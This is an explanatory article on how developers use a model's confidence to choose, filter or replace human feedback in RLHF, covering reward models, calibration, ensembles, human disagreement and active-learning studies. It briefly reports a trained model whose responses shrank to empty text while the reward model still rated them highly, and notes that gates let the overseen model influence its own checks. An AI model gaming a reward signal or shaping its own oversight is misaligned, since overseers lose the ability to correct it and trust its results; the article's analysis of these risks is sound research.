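# Letting a model's confidence decide which human feedback it learns from

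## How human feedback trains a model, and where confidence can intervene

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, today usually a language model, on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as whether an answer is helpful or tactful. Human judgments cost money and contain mistakes, so developers often use a model's confidence to decide whether to request, use, reverse or replace a judgment. A rule of this kind is a confidence gate, and it can act at several points in the training process.

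### From comparisons to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its modern form by training software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their picks, and the agents were trained to behave in ways it predicted the contractors would prefer. Because its predictions replaced the contractors' judgments most of the time, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

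The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step recipe for training language models on human feedback. First, developers fine-tune a model on examples until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Next, people compare pairs of its responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

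The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected such pairs by having crowdworkers chat with a model built by the AI company Anthropic and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at every turn. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. A reward model learns from preference pairs to predict which response people would prefer. It is normally a language model whose final layer is modified to return a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response.

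The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these rewards to human choices. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a reward, dividing top and bottom by A's strength leaves

p = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

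where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards and p is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and p climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. A reward model's confidence about a pair is, in the simplest case, the distance of p from 0.5, though whether anyone should take p at face value depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

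Training adjusts the rewards so that the labels become more probable. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap between the two rewards has a magnitude of one minus that probability. A label therefore changes the reward model a lot if the model gave it a low probability, and very little if the model gave it a high one.

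Developers usually go through this process more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which preference data and reward models keep changing, and Bai and colleagues retrained on fresh feedback roughly every week. This repetition makes gates easy to add, because by the time developers gather a second batch of comparisons, they already have a model that can predict the label of every pair in it.

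### Two pairs and three gates

Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B in two preference pairs, by 2 points in the first and 0.2 in the second. The pull in the last two rows is the size of the derivative just described, which measures how strongly a given label would push on the gap between the two scores.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap, A minus B | 2 | 0.2 |
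| Predicted probability that a person prefers A | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Pull if the label is A | 0.12, widening the gap | 0.45, widening the gap |
| Pull if the label is B | 0.88, narrowing the gap | 0.55, narrowing the gap |

Suppose also that a person who reads the first pair prefers B, the response that the model ranks lower. The person may have misread something, or the model may be wrong, and the figure of 0.88 is the same in either case. Bai and colleagues, for example, found three test comparisons on which their reward model was confident but wrong. Each compared an honest admission of ignorance with a polished but subtly misleading answer, and the worst case involved a question about how American presidential elections work.

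**Query selection** happens before labelling. Developers ask people only about the items the model is unsure of, which machine-learning researchers call active learning. In its simplest form, they pick the items whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50%. Here they would pick the second pair, and whichever response a person chose, the label would pull on the gap with a force of about a half. Nobody would be asked about the first pair, so the preference for B would go unrecorded and the pair would neither correct nor reinforce A's 2-point lead.

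In **label filtering**, developers keep, drop or reverse human labels after collecting them, depending on whether a model agrees. The person has now labelled the first pair "B", which the model gave a probability of 0.12. If the cut-off is 0.2, for example, a rule that discards labels below it removes this one, and a rule that reverses them changes it to "A". Both possible labels for the second pair have probabilities above 0.2, so either rule would keep the person's choice. Some cut-offs are much stricter. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept a label without further checks only if their reward model gives it a probability above 0.5, and send the rest to a group of language models for another verdict. However, they apply this rule to pairs that people had not labelled.

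**Label substitution** replaces the human label with the model's own answer wherever the model is confident enough. The older name for this is self-training, and the model's answer is called a pseudo-label. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets the confidence threshold at 0.8. The first pair passes at 0.88 and enters the training set, while the second is left out. The method rounds the 0.88 to a plain "A", so training treats the label as being as certain as a human one. It then retrains the model and repeats the process. *PerSPL* (2026), a more recent method in the same family, replaces all its pseudo-labels after each round.

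Query selection picks items the model is uncertain about, while label filtering and label substitution favour items it is already confident about. For this reason, *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) describes active learning and self-training as solving opposite problems. *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) explains that both choices make sense because a person's answer is most informative where the model is uncertain, while a machine's answer is most likely to be right where the model is certain.

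The second difference is where the labels come from. In self-training the model supplies them, whereas in active learning, as *Reciprocal Learning* (2024) points out, it affects them only through its choice of questions. A poor rule for choosing questions can waste a budget or leave a blind spot, but it can't add false labels to the data. Substitution can add them, and so can filtering if it reverses labels. In the table, the person's "B" on the first pair would have pulled the 2-point gap inwards with a force of 0.88, more than any other label in the example. Dropping that label cancels the pull, whether or not the label was right. Reversing it, or substituting the model's answer, adds a pull of 0.12 in the other direction, which widens the gap.

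All three gates still keep the person's preference for B on the first pair from reaching the reward model. They become harder to tell apart when developers combine them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) spends a limited budget for human labels on selected comparisons and uses an AI's probabilities to supervise the rest, so every pair contributes to training. Lambert reports that studies with broader evaluations tend to favour such a split, with people labelling a set of challenging items and AI feedback covering most of the data. The pairs that query selection passes over then receive machine labels, so a pipeline that looks like active learning also uses label substitution.

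### Whose confidence

The confidence in the example came from a separate reward model, but it can also come from the language model being trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Instead of a reward gap, it uses a margin, which is how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses this margin to weigh three possibilities for each label: that it is correct, that it is reversed, or that the pair is too close to call. The model being trained therefore helps determine how strongly each label changes it, and in which direction.

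The confidence can also come from an AI rater, a language model that developers prompt to choose the better of two responses. Lambert explains that developers of early versions checked whether the rater gave a higher probability to the letter A or B, while raters now more commonly write out their reasoning before they choose.

It matters which of these a gate relies on, because a model that vets its own training labels provides no independent check. A separate reward model or rater might, but it is doubtful how independent that check would be, since models with shared origins may make the same mistakes. Shared origins are common. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

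A single value of p also doesn't show why a model is unsure. A value of 0.55 may mean that people would split almost evenly on the pair, or that the reward model was trained on too few similar pairs. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, and *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that this leaves out the uncertainty that comes from limited training data.

### Why developers gate at all

The most obvious reason is that human feedback takes time and money. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues typically took three to five seconds per answer. Comparing two long responses to a hard question takes much longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used deliberately challenging queries, and annotators took about seven minutes to simply choose between two responses. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from one dollar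 to more than ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent, and treats a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as a small one.

Human labels are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues built into their model a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is a good argument for label filtering, since it suggests that a model can average out errors in individual labels. But the result rests on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample. People can also disagree without either being wrong. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed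 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to gather feedback efficiently and without bias where preferences are highly subjective.

Some tasks are too hard for people to judge well, however carefully they look. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no reviewer could reliably call safe or unsafe. Labels on such work would contain errors that depend on the item, which are much harder to deal with than random slips. The researchers imitated this situation by training strong models on labels from weak ones. One of their remedies was an extra training term that strengthens the strong model's confidence in its own answer, even where the weak label contradicts it.

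These reasons do not all favour the same gate. Tight budgets favour query selection and label substitution, and noise favours filtering. Poor human judgement favours filtering or substitution and, if anything, counts against query selection, because the items a model is unsure about may also be the ones people find hardest.

Confidence gates are open to three objections. They may entrench the model's errors, because human feedback is least likely to correct the errors the model is confident about. They may hide minority judgments, because the model can assign the same low probability to a considered label that differs from the majority's as to a careless one. And they may weaken human oversight, because the model that people are meant to check influences which checks take place and which count.

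## What a model's confidence measures

In the worked example, the reward model's confidence was a single probability, 0.88. Developers can compute confidence in several other ways, and two methods can give very different figures for the same item. Some methods estimate how likely a verdict is to be right, while others estimate how much the model could still learn from a label.

### How developers compute confidence

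The cheapest measure is the probability margin between two verdicts. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute it for an AI rater that answers with a single letter. Their confidence score is

c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters. A score of zero means that both letters are equally likely. In a Bradley-Terry reward model the same quantity is simply the size of the reward gap, so the pair with a gap of 2 would score 2.

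Zhu and colleagues set their margin threshold at 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. When the margin is below 5, the model reviews the pair again in writing before giving a final verdict. The gate triggers more computation rather than a request for a human label, but the results still help test whether the margin picks out the hard pairs. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy was 76.8% with no second review, 82.9% with a second review of every pair, and 81.1% with the gate, so the gate kept about 70% of the gain from reviewing every pair.

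Developers can estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the most common answer comes up. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared this measure, called agreement, with two others on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. All three correlations are weak, and 50 questions are too few to rank the measures. Agreement also can't detect a consistent misconception, because the model will repeat it in every sample.

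Stated confidence is the number a model gives when a developer asks how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating it as interchangeable with the probabilities inside the model, because either can be well calibrated when the other is not. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), Lail asked an AI rater to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. When the description contained no information about a die's bias, the rater's stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100. When it mentioned only that the die was weighted, the average fell to 0.4. The rater's actual errors were almost the same in both cases. The rater may have assumed that a die was fair unless told otherwise, but a gate that relied on its stated confidence would still have treated the first group of predictions as reliable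 and the second as unreliable.

Instead of using the model's answer, developers can also estimate confidence from its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small model that predicts something from these activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe on an AI rater's activations at the last token to predict whether the rater's verdict was right. Such a probe takes little compute to run, but training it requires verdicts already marked right or wrong, which for preferences means human labels.

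The last two measures capture the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. An ensemble is a group of models, or of small output layers on top of one shared model, that differ in their random starting points or training data. When their scores for a response diverge, the training data was not enough to determine the score. *RewardUQ* sets confidence bounds at the average reward plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap.

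Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 0, which gives a predicted probability of 0.88 that a person prefers A. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the multiplier is 2, the intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from −0.6 to 0.6. They don't overlap, so the prediction is confident. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the intervals run from 0.8 to 3.2 and from −1.2 to 1.2. These overlap, and the probability could lie between 0.40 and 0.99. An ordinary reward model would output 0.88 in both cases.

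### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless to a gate. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on each of 100 pairs and is right on 70 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold lets through either all the pairs or none, so the gate can't separate the 30 mistakes from the rest.

A model that always gives 70% confidence lacks discrimination, which researchers often measure by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation. This model scores exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

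A badly calibrated model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Suppose another model gives 99% confidence to its 70 right answers and 95% to its 30 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, because its average confidence is about 98% and its accuracy is only 70%. But its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 97% would reject every wrong answer. A developer who didn't know this and chose a threshold of 80%, as in one of the self-training methods described earlier, would accept all 30 wrong answers.

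Different gates require different properties of a confidence measure. Sending the least confident tenth of all pairs to people requires only a good ranking. Accepting every label above 80% also requires calibration, so that labels given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Confidence measures differ in both ranking and calibration. On ranking, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports AUROC values between 0.6 and 0.8 for probes on items where the model's stated confidence was close to chance.

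RewardUQ compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small output layers, an ensemble of eight lightly retrained copies of the model, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian calculation on the final layer. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. They ranked the results by a score that rises with the share of correct predictions that are confident and falls with the share of incorrect predictions that are confident.

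The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of output layers beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the underlying model frozen did much better when that model was already a reward model than when it was a general-purpose one. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to the larger models' greater overconfidence. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was mostly below 0.1 for all four methods. The study didn't use the uncertainty estimates to choose or replace any labels, so it doesn't settle which method would make the best gate.

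### Model ignorance and human division

A model's prediction can be near 50% because the model has too little data or because people disagree. More labels would reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but the disagreement, which is one kind of aleatoric uncertainty, would remain. Developers can use an ensemble to calculate the two separately.

The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two responses it is

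H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The expected information from one more label is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. Here are two ensembles of three members with the same average:

| | Members disagree | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities that a person prefers A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
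| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average (total uncertainty) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of each member's prediction | 0.47, 1, 0.47 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Average of those entropies | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information from a label | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

A label is informative to the extent that it helps show which ensemble members predict better. Suppose three members start with equal weight and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer A. If the person does prefer A, Bayes' rule changes the weights from one third each to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the weighted prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If all three members instead predict 0.5, the weights and the prediction stay the same, however many labels are collected.

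A gate that uses only the average would request labels for these two pairs equally often, although a label would help with only one of them. Lail tested how much this matters in practice, using a method that doesn't need an ensemble. The method counts an AI rater's prediction as a certain number of human labels and adds the real labels to that number. The smaller the total, the greater the estimated ignorance. In the dice experiment, where the true probabilities were known, this estimate correlated at 0.66 with the rater's actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the rolls were divided.

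Lail then tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence follows from the other. Collecting more labels for the tenth of items with the highest estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the tenth with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The results were close because the method estimated that the rater's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every item, so ranking by ignorance was almost the same as counting labels. The separation works, but on real human disagreement it has yet to prove better than the much simpler rule of counting labels.

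Collecting more labels doesn't stop people from disagreeing with each other, making slips or changing their minds. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that asking the same person twice can separate lasting disagreement from slips and changes of mind. When disagreement is lasting, different people contradict each other more often than they contradict themselves. A method that assumes a single true reward can't make this distinction. For example, the confidence intervals in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) allow annotators to differ in reliability, but the method treats a person who regularly prefers the lower-scoring response as a non-expert or an adversary.

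### Whether models notice that people divide

The three members that each gave 0.5 were useful because their prediction was assumed to match how people divide. Real models' predictions are often far from the actual split.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested whether vision models hesitate or contradict each other on the images that people disagree about. Eight models were trained on two datasets whose test images had each been labelled by several people. One has 3,572 photographs of facial expressions, with up to ten labels each, and the other has 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people. On 33.5% of the faces and 50.4% of the animals and vehicles, people disagreed but all eight models gave the same answer. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from about 0.41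 to 0.55 on the faces and from 0.24 to 0.35 on the animals and vehicles.

The 50.4% sounds worse than it is, because one stray vote among 51 people is enough to make an image count as divided, and average disagreement on the objects was only 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement among the models was also somewhat informative. On the faces, they were unanimous on 81% of the images that people agreed about and 46% of the others. Still, a confidence threshold did little to screen out the ambiguous images. When Singh and Pakrashi kept only images on which the models' average confidence exceeded 95%, disagreement among the models almost vanished, but human disagreement was still 63% of its overall average on the faces and 76% on the objects.

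A model's confidence depends partly on what it learns to predict. Developers often reduce several people's votes to the majority's choice before training. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five annotators will choose A about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A model that learned from majorities of 101 should therefore give A a probability of 0.98, which is perfectly calibrated for the majority's choice but much too high for the next person's, since that person has only a 60% chance of choosing A.

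The same problem appears in preference data, where majority voting doesn't fully explain it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The paper then tested whether reward models give these pairs smaller reward gaps than the pairs people agree on. The AUROC for ordinary reward models was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

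Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice. On one dataset, this made the model less confident on agreed pairs but no better at spotting divided ones. The average probability it gave to its preferred response on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67, while the AUROC for spotting divided pairs went from 0.458 to 0.438. An AI rater also failed to distinguish the two kinds of pair on the same dataset, picking a winner in 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

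Reward models that predict a range of rewards for each response do somewhat better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, they reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, and the best of them predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap, so it can't distinguish two similar responses from two very different ones that divide people. A model that predicts an average reward and a spread could make that distinction, but preference pairs alone don't determine those values. For example, average rewards of 2 and 0 with a spread of 1 each imply the same choices as average rewards of 4 and 0 with a spread of 2 each. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels per response, which show whether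 it meets a low and a high standard of quality. In their experiments, those labels came from other reward models or AI raters, so the new model could learn their blind spots.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that rewards cluster around one average, so its model can predict, for instance, that some people will love a response and others hate it. The model predicted separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that received both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. This is progress, but a gate that relied on these predictions would wrongly flag many responses on which people agree and miss more than a third of the polarising ones.

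On questions of legal philosophy, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that language models hesitate on the same dimensions as human annotators. Those models could choose a "hard to say" option, which a forced choice between A and B doesn't offer. But *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study across several tasks in which language models generally struggled to predict human disagreement. Before trusting a model to recognise when people disagree, developers would have to check it on items with several human labels each.

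### Two hard cases

If all three members of an ensemble give A a 0.95 probability of being preferred, but practically everyone prefers B, the ensemble has made a confident error. The margin is large, the members agree and the expected information from a label is zero, so by all three measures asking a person looks like a waste of money. The members may agree only because they share a base model and training data.

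Good calibration doesn't expose the error either. If a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.95 on 1,000 pairs, a developer can expect about 50 mistakes but can't tell from the score which 50 pairs are wrong. A probe may flag some errors that the margin misses, and an ensemble with more varied members may disagree where this one doesn't. Mistakes that all the available measures miss will be found only if people label items that the gate would not have sent them, for example by auditing a random sample of those items.

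Suppose the model again gives A a probability of 0.95, but people split evenly. The model overestimates how much people agree, though neither answer is wrong. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this error, and even a calibration test can miss it. Suppose the model also gives its answer a probability of 0.95 on each of another 1,000 pairs, and that everyone agrees with it on 900 of them while people split evenly on the other 100. If one person labels each pair, about 950 labels will match the model's answer, the number expected from a calibrated model.

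The result would be the same if the model were right on 950 pairs and wrong on 50. In both cases, the model is equally confident on every pair, and about 50 labels contradict it. Those labels might correct the model's errors or reflect real disagreement among people, and some could be labeling mistakes. To tell these apart, developers need more labels on the same pairs, including repeat labels from the same people.

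## Asking people only where the model is unsure

Query selection uses a confidence measure to rank questions. Developers start with a pool of unlabelled response pairs and train a first model on a small random batch that people have labelled. The model then scores every remaining pair by how useful its label would be. Developers send the highest-scoring pairs to people, retrain the model on all the labels so far, and score the pool again, because the new labels change which pairs the model is unsure about. They repeat this until the budget runs out.

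In 1994, David Lewis and William Gale introduced uncertainty sampling to train text classifiers. This method selects the items for which the model's predicted probability is closest to 50%. Query by committee, from the same period, trains several models and selects the items on which their predictions differ.

Christiano and colleagues brought the committee approach to RLHF. They trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent contractors the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of the committee that predicts a win for the first clip. If each of three predictors casts one vote, the score can only be 0 for a unanimous vote or 2/9 for a split one, so it separates contested pairs from uncontested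 ones but cannot rank the contested pairs.

To test the rule, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on randomly chosen pairs. For this comparison, they generated labels from each task's true score instead of using contractors, with 700 labels for a robot task and usually 5,500 for an Atari game. Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. Collecting all the labels at the start of training did more obvious harm. In Pong, it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

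### How to score a pair

Most scoring rules use the size of the gap between the two predicted rewards (g), the margin of error on that gap (w), or both. The table shows five rules applied to three pairs, with each rule's choice in bold.

| Rule | Score | Gap 3, give or take 2 | Gap 0.2, give or take 0.4 | Gap 1, give or take 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | g, lowest first | 3 | **0.2** | 1 |
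| Widest interval | w, highest first | **2** | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Remaining uncertainty | w − g, highest first | −1 | 0.2 | **0.5** |
| Widest probability range | sigmoid(g + w) − sigmoid(g − w), highest first | 0.26 | 0.20 | **0.55** |
| Largest plausible gap | sigmoid(g + w), highest first | **0.99** | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The smallest-margin rule is Lewis and Gale's idea applied to pairs, since a small gap means a probability near 50%. It ignores how precisely the model has estimated the gap. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that rules based only on the width of the interval ignore the size of the gap. A gap of 3, give or take 2, is imprecise, but the whole interval lies above zero, so there is little doubt about which response people prefer. Their rule measures how much the interval's half-width, w, would have to shrink before the interval excluded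 zero, which is w − g for a gap of size g.

Zhao and Jun show how much this can matter with a simple case of d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a tiny true gap of ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based on width spreads its questions evenly and needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Their rule stops asking about a pair once the answer is clear, so the number it needs is proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, those expressions come to 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

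The table leaves out the expected information from a label because calculating it requires each ensemble member's prediction, not just a margin of error.

The last two rules in the table come from work on dueling bandits, a family of problems in which a program learns by comparing two options at a time. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compute an upper and a lower bound for each response's reward from an ensemble. The best case for A against B sets A's upper bound against B's lower bound:

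highest plausible probability of A = sigmoid(upper(A) − lower(B))

The worst case reverses the bounds. An existing rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest gap between the best and worst cases. Melikidze and colleagues' new rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest best case. It is meant to find two responses that probably differ a lot in quality, even if the model is already fairly sure which is better.

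Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, go further and recommend asking people to label the pairs with the largest predicted gap, regardless of uncertainty. They reason that a label has the most effect where the model is confidently wrong. In the first worked example, this rule would favour the pair with the 2-point gap, which ordinary query selection skips.

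The size of the pull only partly supports this reasoning. If the model is right about 88% of such pairs, as it predicts, a label's average pull is only 0.21, compared with 0.5 for an evenly balanced pair, because most labels confirm the prediction. The average rises above 0.5 only if the model is wrong on more than half of such pairs. That may happen early in training, and Muldrew and colleagues did find that their rule selected many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong. Melikidze and colleagues suggest another reason large gaps help, which is that labels are less noisy when the answers clearly differ in quality.

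### Savings on recorded human labels

The best evidence that query selection saves human labels comes from experiments on existing datasets, in which researchers hide the labels and reveal only the ones a rule selects. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, did this with nearly 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing pairs by expected information alone did no better than choosing at random, which matched a negative result Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022.

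Melo and colleagues traced the failure to duplicates. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and when they chose by expected information, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. They added a second term to the score:

score = expected information + β × spread of the chosen prompts

The spread estimates how widely the prompts are scattered in the language model's internal representation, and β sets its weight. Selection with this score needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer when the models were tested on news articles instead. On Reddit posts, the reduction was about the same with base models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters as with the original 7 billion. However, the study measured only how well the models predicted held-out human preferences, and didn't use these models to train a language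 model.

Zhao and Jun tested their w − g rule on the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out labels more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection and the smallest-margin rule. The smallest-margin rule improved slowly at first but had almost caught up by the end. In a second test, the trained reward models chose the best of eight responses to each prompt, and two larger reward models rated the choices. The results favoured the w − g rule, although some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so training the whole model might give different results.

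Both studies used labels from people and counted each label as the same amount of work. A person who has to choose between two nearly equal responses may take longer and answer less reliably. If so, collecting a third fewer labels would reduce working time by less than a third.

### When random selection does as well

Studies that fine-tune a language model on the selected data have more mixed results, and they usually get the feedback from an AI instead of people. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label the pairs and to judge the results. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to write positive film reviews and one to summarise Reddit posts. With 256 labels, the film-review model beat its starting version in 82% of comparisons when they chose the pairs by largest gap, and in 76% when they chose at random. With 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%. On the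 summaries, the advantage was 4 percentage points at 512 labels. Choosing by gap made no difference in the first batch of 128 on either task, because the model ranked those pairs before it had learned anything about GPT-4's preferences.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tried a similar method on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. They picked the prompts on which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap, and took labels from several reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. This active selection gave no consistent improvement over random selection. When they trained one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to be harmless, the win rates with one reward model as judge were 61.5% for active selection and 60.9% for random selection. With GPT-5 mini as judge, they were 66.4% for active selection and 85.1% for random selection.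 Each training cycle took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models need so little adjustment that training on almost any sample of their own responses is enough. Selection did have one benefit in their experiments, where some small models trained on random pairs lost much of their general ability in some runs. Gemma-2B, for example, lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks with one of the reward models as judge, while active selection left its score almost unchanged. The study is weaker evidence against choosing pairs by uncertainty, because its rule favours the pairs with the largest gaps. Smallest-margin and information-based rules might have done better or worse.

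It also illustrates the danger of using a model's judgments in place of people's. During one training run, Gemma-2B's responses became shorter and shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty. The reward model still rated these empty responses above the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares more rules on a larger scale. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, and each rule selected two of the answers for comparison. An AI judge rated them from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used the resulting preference pairs to fine-tune one model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on four general benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model test. They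 treat differences below 0.008 on the general benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise.

| How the two responses were chosen | Responses rated per prompt | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest probability range (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
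| One from a large model and one from a small model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning, and not clearly better for the reward model. Choosing the pairs with the largest plausible gap worked much better for both. With this rule, or a related one that uses random draws from the ensemble's estimates, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 chosen at random. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full unselected dataset.

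The last row of the table casts doubt on whether uncertainty estimates explain the gain in fine-tuning. The method in that row pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and always treats the larger model's answer as preferred. It uses no labels, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model, so much of the benefit seems to come from contrasting a good answer with a bad one. But the same data produced by far the worst reward model, so contrast alone isn't enough when the aim is to predict preferences across many kinds of response. The advantage over random selection also depended on the training algorithm. When the dataset was large, random selection did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself.

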